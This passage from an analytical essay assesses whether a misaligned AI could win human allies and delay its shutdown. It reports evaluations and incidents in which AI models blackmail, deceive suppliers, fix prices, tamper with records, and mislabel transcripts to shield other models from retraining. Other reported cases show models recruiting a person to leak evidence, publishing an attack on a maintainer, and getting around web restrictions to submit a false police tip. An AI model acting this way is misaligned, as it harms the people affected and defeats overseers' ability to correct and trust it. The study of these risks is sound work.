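The other study, which a team led by Hackenburg published in *Science*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain to compare ways of making a model more persuasive. Extra training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and instructions about how to argue raised it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the message to the individual made much less difference, so an AI would not need a detailed file on each voter. A small developer could also make a fairly ordinary model much more persuasive with the right training.

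### How long it lasts, and whether it is true

In the *Science* study, roughly 40 percent of the effect remained after a month. In their 2026 project, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversation. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more generous than the control group when they received another £1 about four and a half months later.

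A shift of 1.9 points is quite large so long after a single conversation of about 14 minutes, and most political advertising probably does worse. But the political argument is about disputes that last for years. If an AI moved a legislator's opinion by 13 points in January and the effect faded at the same rate, about 2 points would remain when she voted in the autumn. The AI would have to keep talking to her or give her a reason of her own to stay on its side. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect or whether people get tired of them.

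In the *Science* study, the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* quotes a warning that chatbots built for persuasion may increasingly use misleading information. The 2026 results are more mixed, with some models more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate.

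In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A misaligned AI could therefore lie to one person in private with little immediate risk. Public lies are riskier because journalists and rival campaigns can check them, and an AI that depends on its reputation would lose some of it each time they caught a lie. It could avoid that risk by stating only the facts that help its case, as lobbyists do.

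### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to discuss a subject. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that to be persuaded in ordinary life, a person first has to receive the message and then accept it.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both steps together. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited American voters to use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unaltered chatbot, and one of them finished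 with a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against the user's view.

The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the covert effect was about a tenth the size of the open one and barely distinguishable from zero.

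The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When it did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views moved no further.

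The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two methods. Participants in the open conversation answered the questions immediately afterwards, when its effect was strongest, whereas many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old by then. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times its overall size, but still less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

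The users were also slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it less during the eight weeks, perhaps because the researchers were paying them. A company or an AI that pushed harder would probably persuade users more but also make them more suspicious. Outsiders could also catch it by sending the chatbot the same questions every week and comparing its answers.

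Velez and colleagues list several reasons why a determined company might persuade people more effectively. Their chatbot was told to be subtle and had no special training in persuasion, and its users knew they were in a study. However, people should be easy to move on the issue tested. Even a small effect could matter in a close election. If 30 percent of voters used the same chatbot and it moved 1 percent of those users from one side to the other, the margin in a two-way vote would change by 0.6 percentage points.

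A separate test in the same project suggests that the danger might be greater where users often raise the subject on which a chatbot is slanted. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Those users' views moved by about half as much as in the open conversation about basic income, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later. A slanted chatbot can evidently persuade people if the subject comes up, but voters seldom ask a chatbot about politics. In one week in September 2026, only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. An official who uses an AI to draft rules for AI companies, however, raises the relevant subject every day.

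### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, is the best-known blackmail experiment. As Nolan (2025) describes in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, the researchers gave a model access to a fictional company's internal emails. The emails revealed that the model was about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Anthropic tested 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a more extreme version, most of the 16 were willing to let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

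The scenario left the model little else to do, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm." A real employee facing dismissal can argue, appeal or look for another job. It is also unlikely that the person replacing an AI would have a secret and that the secret would be in the mailbox. The experiment shows that many models from mid-2025 did not treat blackmail as forbidden when the scenario steered them towards it, but it doesn't measure how often they would have chosen it in ordinary work.

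Even if only one task in ten million gave an AI both a motive for blackmail and a secret to use, a company whose models performed a billion tasks a year would have a hundred such cases. But a hundred attempts would also give investigators a lot of evidence, even if most victims kept quiet.

### Whether newer models still do it

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored perfectly on this evaluation, never committing blackmail. The researchers now believe that earlier models' blackmail came mostly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and that later safety training failed to remove it. That safety training consisted mostly of conversations and did not cover models acting on their own with tools.

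When they tried to fix the problem, training a model on good behaviour in situations very similar to the test reduced misconduct only from 22 percent to 15. Adding an explanation of the values behind each choice brought it down to 3 percent. The researchers achieved about the same improvement with a much smaller set of examples in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. In another experiment, training on documents describing the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19. This is encouraging because training that improves behaviour in unfamiliar situations is more valuable than training that fixes one test.

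A perfect score may also mean that a model recognises the test. The unbroken run of perfect scores begins with Haiku 4.5. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes that model's system card, which describes Anthropic's safety tests. Haiku 4.5 had often remarked that the blackmail scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic declined to publish the full results and wrote that it did not trust them to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

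Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) mention in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that when researchers suppressed the internal signals Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent. That is still far below Opus 4's 96 percent, so the improvement looks mostly real, but the rate of 0 depended partly on the model recognising the test. This awareness may become a bigger problem. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models and could largely tell tests from real use, though so far this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

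*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports an independent replication of two of the original scenarios on models from several companies. Every model clearly refused to pass confidential files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, many runs hit a length limit while the model was still explaining its refusal. With so little bad behaviour to reduce, the researchers could not tell whether their own safety method worked. Developers have had more than a year to train against the published scenarios, and the researchers called for harder ones that are less widely known.

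In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic says that its audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose catastrophic action on its own. Later in 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, which were unrelated to blackmail.

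### A model that looked for human allies

Lynch and colleagues used simulated workplaces to look for new kinds of misconduct in models from six companies. One case came closer than any other experiment to the central step in the political argument. Claude Opus 4.5 played an office assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that the company was about to exaggerate the safety of a new model. It told the team leader and then the company's leadership, who told it to drop the matter. After the release, a colleague resigned and the evidence disappeared from a shared drive. The assistant tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

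In its private reasoning, the assistant then made a list headed "human allies" and settled on Jenny, a frightened junior researcher who might be willing to act. It showed her the evidence, told her time was running out, and promised her every document it had if she decided to go ahead. When she did, it helped her write an innocent-looking question, which she posted where researchers at rival companies could see it. The assistant had also warned her about the danger to her job and said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career.

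The assistant offered no money and made no threats. Jenny already had doubts, and the assistant gave her the means to act on them. Blocking its email did not stop it, because it went through a person who still had access. Someone trying to limit what an AI can do would have to consider the people it talks to as well as its technical permissions.

The case supports only limited conclusions. Another AI played Jenny, so the assistant persuaded no real person. The researchers had been searching for striking failures and chose this transcript because it was one. The assistant was trying to expose a false safety claim, not to gain power, and many people would sympathise with it. Models leaked confidential information themselves in only 9 of 260 runs of this scenario, and the researchers had no reliable automatic way to count how often models coached someone else to leak it.

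In another case from the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. An AI that does this might become very valuable to an unscrupulous owner, though its usefulness would depend on other people not finding out.

Lynch and colleagues also tested whether AIs protect one another. They asked models to judge transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant." In one version, the judge learned that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86 percent of these cases, compared with 17 percent when the consequence was reversed. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74 percent and 3 percent. When given the option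 to decline, the Claude models usually did, but some still gave the wrong label in up to 27 percent of cases.

Models from other companies mislabelled between 1 and 14 percent of the transcripts, though the researchers had picked subjects that Claude models care about, and different subjects might have revealed similar bias in the other models. The judges' bias matters for predicting which side other AIs would take. Sharing the values of the model they protected was enough to make the judges unreliable, even though they had no agreement with it and expected nothing in return. A company that uses one AI to monitor another copy of the same model should expect some of this bias, especially when the misconduct has a moral motive.

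Open disagreement was more common than secrecy, however. In 11 of 20 runs of a different scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project it objected to. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in a total of 200 runs. Many of those ten did halt or change the work without permission, but they then told the team.

### Payment, cartels and broken promises

Few experiments have directly tested bribery by an AI, in which it offers a real person money for help or protection. Economists already have a way to study bribery between people. In the game described in *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (2026), players decide how much to contribute to a common fund and can offer a private payment to a judge. The judge sees every contribution and offer, accepts or rejects each payment, and decides whom to punish. Replacing one player with an AI would show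 whether it offers bribes to avoid punishment and whether people accept them. The experiment would be cheap to run and could use real money.

The closest evidence comes from simulated markets. Vending-Bench, a simulation run by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a vending machine to make as much money as possible in a year. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. No one tells them to cheat or rewards them for honesty.

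In an early experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing ring and raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied having done so. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs and planned to turn a rival into a customer that depended on it. An AI might make itself hard to remove by creating similar dependence, although here the victim was another shopkeeper. Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. It also remarked that its customers were part of a simulation, so it may have treated the experiment as a game.

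Most of these alliances did not last. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a simulated street in San Francisco. According to Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian article *Claude Opus 5 Became "Ruthless" Running a Vending Machine* (2026), all three paid $1.50 for a bottle of water, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus sold no water the next day. Opus accused Sol of manipulation and matched the new price. Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) counts 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3.

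The profit from undercutting the others explains the betrayal. Suppose the street buys 30 bottles a day and customers always choose the cheapest machine. At the agreed price, each model sells 10 bottles and makes $6.50 a day. If one model charges a cent less, it sells all 30 and makes $19.20. If the others match it the next day, each makes $6.40 a day from then on. The cheat gains $12.70 on the first day and loses 10 cents a day afterwards, so its losses take about four months to exceed its gain. No court would enforce the agreement, and the management never intervened. This is a very simple commitment problem, and the models did nothing to solve it.

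AIs that cheat one another over a cent would struggle to keep a secret coalition together through several elections, and human allies would have reason to doubt their promises. But the game rewarded betrayal, and a bad reputation could do the models little harm once the simulated year ended. An AI that had to deal with the same companies and politicians for a decade might behave better purely out of self-interest.

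The newest results, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), are slightly different. None of the three models colluded, but all of them deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 kept quiet about duplicate shipments and made this a written policy. GPT-6 Sol turned its $500 into an average of $14,428 when it ran alone, so its dishonesty evidently didn't prevent it from making a large profit.

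Broader safety reviews can miss this kind of behaviour or count it as minor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published a week before Sizov's account of the price war, reported no new concerning alignment properties. Both findings can be right, because a model that lies to suppliers because its owner wants profit may have no goals of its own. The distinction hardly matters to the supplier, but it matters to the political argument, since a system that cheats on its owner's behalf will normally let its owner switch it off.

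An AI could also pay someone with a favour, and a scenario in Lynch and colleagues comes close to this. A founder who is closing his company asks an AI to alter records that show a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. A founder whose AI has hidden evidence for him has a strong reason to keep investigators away from the AI. However, in another run GPT-5.5 read the same files, contacted the company's lawyer and warned the investors while the founder was away, so someone who relies on an AI to keep secrets can't be sure that it will.

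### From a changed mind to a lasting ally

Changing someone's opinion is much easier than gaining an ally. The participants who moved 13 points towards a policy did not have to act on their new opinion, and nobody in these experiments gave up more than a pound. An ally of a misaligned AI might have to vote against their party, turn down a safer product or defy a court order, and keep doing so after newspapers turned against them. A company that makes a tenth of its revenue from an AI has a continuing reason to defend it, whereas a chatbot's effect on a voter's opinion can fade over the following months.

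Persuasion experiments leave out the most promising way for an AI to gain support, which is to be useful. They measure how well an AI can persuade strangers in a few minutes with words alone. People become attached to products they use, and firms become dependent on them, over months, and researchers can't easily reproduce either process in a laboratory. Weak results from covert persuasion are therefore evidence against that method, but little evidence about whether an AI could win allies by being useful.

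Tests show that some models will make blackmail threats, but the tests end before the victim responds. To learn whether blackmail would gain an AI anything, researchers would need to know how many people comply, for how long, and how many tell a colleague in the first week. They can't ethically threaten real people with exposure, but they could use role-playing games in which participants risk losing a cash bonus, though losing £50 is a poor substitute for losing a marriage or a career.

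Politicians are also harder to isolate than survey participants. A participant reads one persuader's case with nobody to contradict it, while a senator has specialist staff, donors with their own interests, and a rival eager to campaign against "the AI's candidate." Knowledge also seems to help a little. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The senator's opponents would also have AI models to write their arguments. If both sides have equally persuasive systems, much of the advantage could cancel out, unless one company controls both and decides what they argue for.

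An AI might not need to persuade senators if it can persuade its auditors, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that misaligned systems could influence the people who audit them. An auditor reads long, detailed text from the AI for hours at a time, depends on it for much of the technical information, and raises the subject on which persuasion would help the AI. These conditions resemble those in the experiments much more than an election campaign does. Auditors have colleagues and some training in scepticism, but nobody has tested whether these are enough to protect them. A useful experiment would give professional auditors a flawed system that argues for its own release, let half of them consult a second AI from another company, and compare the two groups' decisions after several weeks.

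## What deployed AI systems have shown

In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew a chatbot model that many people had used for more than a year, which unintentionally created something close to a real-world test of how attached people become to an AI.

### GPT-4o and its defenders

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. It had a reputation for pleasing people, and in April 2025 OpenAI had to undo an update that made it too agreeable. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and most users lost access. Many protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI soon brought the model back for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts.

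On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that its newer models now offered more warmth and more control over style, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 percent was several hundred thousand people. The figure probably also understates the model's popularity, because free users could not choose it. If 5 percent of users paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it.

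The protesters had several reasons for wanting GPT-4o back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13 percent described relying on it, often for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a relationship with it, 29 percent mentioned users' rights, and 28 percent mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement.

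*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a reasoned judgement that the newer models were worse. Wu's figures provide some evidence of both. Either way, the supporters acted from their own motives, as an AI's allies would under the political argument.

GPT-4o had learned to please whoever it was talking to, and users became loyal to it as a side effect, without it trying to gather supporters. So an AI can have defenders before it has any plan or much strategic skill. It is harder to say how many more supporters an AI could win if it tried. It might win many more by asking lonely users for political help, but some of them would probably find the request alarming, and others would publish it.

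Accusing the model of being unsafe did not end the protest either. Wu quotes a November 2025 post in which an OpenAI employee known online as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. Posting peaked three months later. This is only weak evidence that supporters would ignore a real warning, since a rude post is much less persuasive than a documented investigation.

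### Why the defenders lost

The protest succeeded in August but failed in February, even though people posted more the second time. In August, OpenAI had removed the model abruptly and could easily give it back to subscribers. By February, OpenAI had spent months improving the replacements, most users had moved to them, and the company gave about two weeks' notice of the removal.

The way OpenAI removed the model may also have mattered. Lai found that 16 of the 31 posts with the strongest language about coercion, such as "forced" or "imposed," also made claims about rights, compared with about 15 percent of the other posts. Lai treats this as suggestive because the group is small. A company retiring an old product can give months of warning, but a government that thinks an AI is dangerous may not want to warn it at all. If the pattern is real, the safest way to shut down such an AI could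 also be the one that angers its supporters most.

The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each. A group like this can win a concession from a company when its members care a great deal and the concession is cheap. To block a government's shutdown order, it would need officials who could delay the order, large firms with money at stake, or enough voters in the right places. If GPT-4o had 500,000 devoted supporters, all American and spread evenly across the 435 congressional districts, each district would have about 1,150 of them among roughly 760,000 residents. Most representatives could safely ignore them.

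The protests helped keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months. The political argument is concerned with delays in which an AI gains on its opponents. GPT-4o gained nothing from the extra time, while OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so in the terms of the delay model only its opponents grew stronger. A model that was improving itself, or helping to train its successor, could have grown stronger during those six months.

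Even after the February retirement, developers could still use versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, although the company withdrew the version closest to ChatGPT's on 17 February. Three days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had already begun building substitutes. A chatbot that imitates GPT-4o's style isn't the same system. But if OpenAI had published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model), a few hundred supporters could have kept GPT-4o itself running, however little political influence they had.

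### How costly would a shutdown be?

Far more people rely on AI for ordinary work than are devoted to one model, and some of them work in government. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, December 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders report that 20 percent of staff in American state legislatures said they used AI by about the end of 2024, and another 40 percent were considering it. France built a model to help its parliament deal with amendments, and judges in several countries have consulted chatbots about rulings. The American agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, began a scheme that pays companies to use AI to reject requests for wasteful treatment. Private insurers that cover about thirty million people under Medicare also widely use algorithms to approve or deny care.

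These figures show how widely institutions use AI, but not how badly they would cope without it. A legislative aide who loses a chatbot goes back to drafting letters without it and works longer hours. An insurer that has dismissed its claims reviewers might need months to hire and train new ones. How much a shutdown would disrupt an organisation therefore depends heavily on whether it can still do the work the old way, and the disruption would probably be worse the longer it had used AI.

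But much of this is dependence on AI in general. The companies in the Medicare scheme earn money by rejecting requests, and they would presumably accept any model that did this well. They would have a strong reason to oppose a ban on all AI, but little reason to defend one suspect system if a competitor's worked equally well.

Suppose AI saves a firm $100,000 a month. A ban on all AI would cost the firm $1.2 million in the first year. If the government shut down only the system the firm uses, the firm could switch to a competitor's. If the new system saved 95 percent as much, the firm would lose $5,000 a month. With $50,000 in switching costs, its first-year loss would be $110,000, less than a tenth of the cost of a full ban.

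Customers already make smaller moves like this often. OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after retiring GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations whose work relies on an older model can keep using it for a limited transition period. A company would probably not retire models this quickly if its customers could not adapt.

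Moving to a newer model from the same company may not remove the danger, though, because the successor could have learned the same goals or been trained with the suspect system's help. A competitor's model would be a safer replacement, but the competitor might not have enough computing power to serve everyone. If the firm in the example had to wait four months for access, its first-year loss would rise from $110,000 to $490,000. Governments could reduce this cost by making sure rival companies have spare capacity and public offices test a second supplier's system before they need it.

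Loyalty to a particular model and dependence on AI could also reinforce each other. Schneier and Sanders worry about one company's product becoming dominant throughout the courts. If it did, even judges with no affection for it would find it hard to give up, and the company could truthfully warn that a shutdown would delay thousands of cases. This dependence would be a bigger obstacle for the government than supporters like those of GPT-4o.

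### Agents that hire people and spend money

AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, have already hired people and spent real money with their owners' permission. In April 2026, Andon Labs, the company behind the vending machine simulations, had an agent named Luna running Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease. Luna had a company credit card, a phone, email and access to security cameras, according to AI Directory's *Andon Labs opens San Francisco store managed by AI agent Luna*. It found painters on Yelp, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers.

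Luna's own account, a blog post called *On Running a Real Business*, largely agrees. Thirteen days after the shop opened, Luna wrote that it had access to the bank account, purchasing and hiring, had arranged to sell local artists' work, and had started a book club. But Luna's account isn't reliable. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, reports that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop, watched its employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own post, says Luna chose not to tell job candidates it was an AI when it thought this would hurt its chances of hiring them.

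Luna made most of the daily decisions, but people had set almost all the conditions. Andon Labs signed the lease, supplied the money and told Luna to make a profit. Fortune (2026) reports that the two workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. That guarantee protects the workers and makes them less dependent on Luna. If switching Luna off stopped their wages, they would have a good reason to oppose it.

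The artists more closely resemble the allies in the political argument, because each gains a little if the shop survives. But they would gain as much from a human manager who sold their work, and Luna had an ordinary commercial reason to approach them.

Andon Labs also had an agent called Mona run a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. So people may take instructions and wages from an AI without becoming loyal to it, and working closely with it gives them many chances to notice its mistakes.

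### An agent that attacked a critic

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, widely used free software for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small change to make the software faster. Shambaugh rejected the change, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog) that the agent was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting its code.

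Shambaugh could see what the agent published, but he did not at first know who owned it or what instructions it had. Its operator came forward anonymously later that month. According to The Decoder, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to free software without human help. The operator apologised, but denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. The operator had an obvious reason to blame the agent, and anonymous claims are hard to check. But if the operator was telling the truth, the agent chose its target and method itself, with barely any supervision from the person who had set it running.

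The agent published its attack immediately instead of threatening to, so this was public pressure rather than blackmail. The attack backfired. Shambaugh wrote a series of posts about it, other developers discussed it, and the operator had to explain what had happened. A more careful agent might have praised Shambaugh's work for six months first, and nobody would have written about that. The agent's apparent aim was only to get a few lines of code accepted, so the case is not evidence of a plan to gain power.

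An AI can also bring strangers together. If Anyone Builds It mentions AIs that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and an AI's output that led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Getting a crowd to a free parade once is much easier than keeping supporters through a long dispute.

### Unintended actions on real websites

In the cases above, someone had deliberately released an agent into the world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of cases in which Claude models acted on real websites during the company's testing or internal use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services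 to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police page seeking information about unsolved murders, it filled in and submitted the form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives.

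Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic had far better access to the records of its own model's actions than any outside investigator would have. In the delay model's main example, the AI overtakes its opponents after 32 months, and 72 days is about 7 percent of that time. One such delay would rarely decide the outcome, but investigators who needed 72 days to find each of ten incidents, one after another, would take about two years.

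The average delay across all incidents could be longer still, because the figures leave out incidents that nobody has detected yet. Claude had also made no effort to hide the false tip.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Like the lies to suppliers in the vending machine simulations, this misbehaviour serves an assigned task. It could become dangerous in a more capable system, but better instructions or training might fix it without changing any deeper goal.

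Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than incidents it had reported earlier in the year, in which Claude models broke into three organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models may have partly believed they were in a simulation. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic also found that the models had kept to the exercises they were given and sometimes tried to stop. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which did not hide the evidence or try to coordinate with other agents.

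An AI with a long-term plan to gain power would probably have done some things that were missing here. It might have kept cultivating the same people after the task that introduced them ended, or spent money on friendships that did nothing for its owner. Most AI tasks are too short to reveal such a pattern. Luna's shop is a better place to look, because several years of emails and payments would show whether the agent did favours for anyone unconnected to the business.

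## The political record on AI, 2021 to 2026

All known participants in the political fights over AI so far have been human. Companies have wanted profits, politicians votes, and campaigners safer products, secure jobs or lower electricity bills. There is no evidence that an AI has taken part for purposes of its own. The record therefore suggests how a long fight over a misaligned AI might run, but it doesn't show that one has begun.

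Most of these fights also concern a whole industry. Stopping one suspect system is a narrower task, and a government might do it quickly even if its general AI law took years.

### How long AI laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force 39 months later, in August 2024. ChatGPT was released during the negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft had hardly considered. To give companies time to prepare, the Act set later deadlines for its duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants (August 2026), and on AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices (August 2027). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27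 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. If the new dates hold, the first high-risk duties will apply 79 months after the Commission proposed them.

This delay happened because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late and European governments worried about their firms falling behind. An AI that wanted more time would not have had to scheme for it, because people were already asking for a delay.

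In the United States, much of the fight has been about who may regulate AI. California's legislature passed a safety bill for the largest models in 2024, seven months after its introduction, but the governor vetoed it. A narrower bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. California took about 20 months from the introduction of the first bill to the signing of the second, roughly half as long as the EU needed.

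Meanwhile, the industry's supporters in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An AI's opponents can campaign for a shutdown in any of the fifty states. A weak national law that overrode state laws would make that campaign much harder, though a strong one would make it easier because a company could not escape it by moving to another state.

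Congress has done little about AI safety. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, and that little came of it. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026. That month, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, points out that the House vote scheduled for that week was about who pays for the electrical equipment that data centres need.

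Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and many of the new members want stricter AI rules. But Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so if everyone votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can sustain it. An AI whose allies only needed to block a new law could therefore succeed with the support of the president and about a third of one chamber. But if an existing law let the president order a shutdown, a third of the Senate would not help, and the AI's allies would need to win over the president or a court.

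In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the political response to AI to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings*. In it, hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a tree-like creature who needs a whole day to greet another tree, while an army cuts down his forest. The comparison fits the AI Act well, but some governments have moved much faster.

### When governments acted quickly

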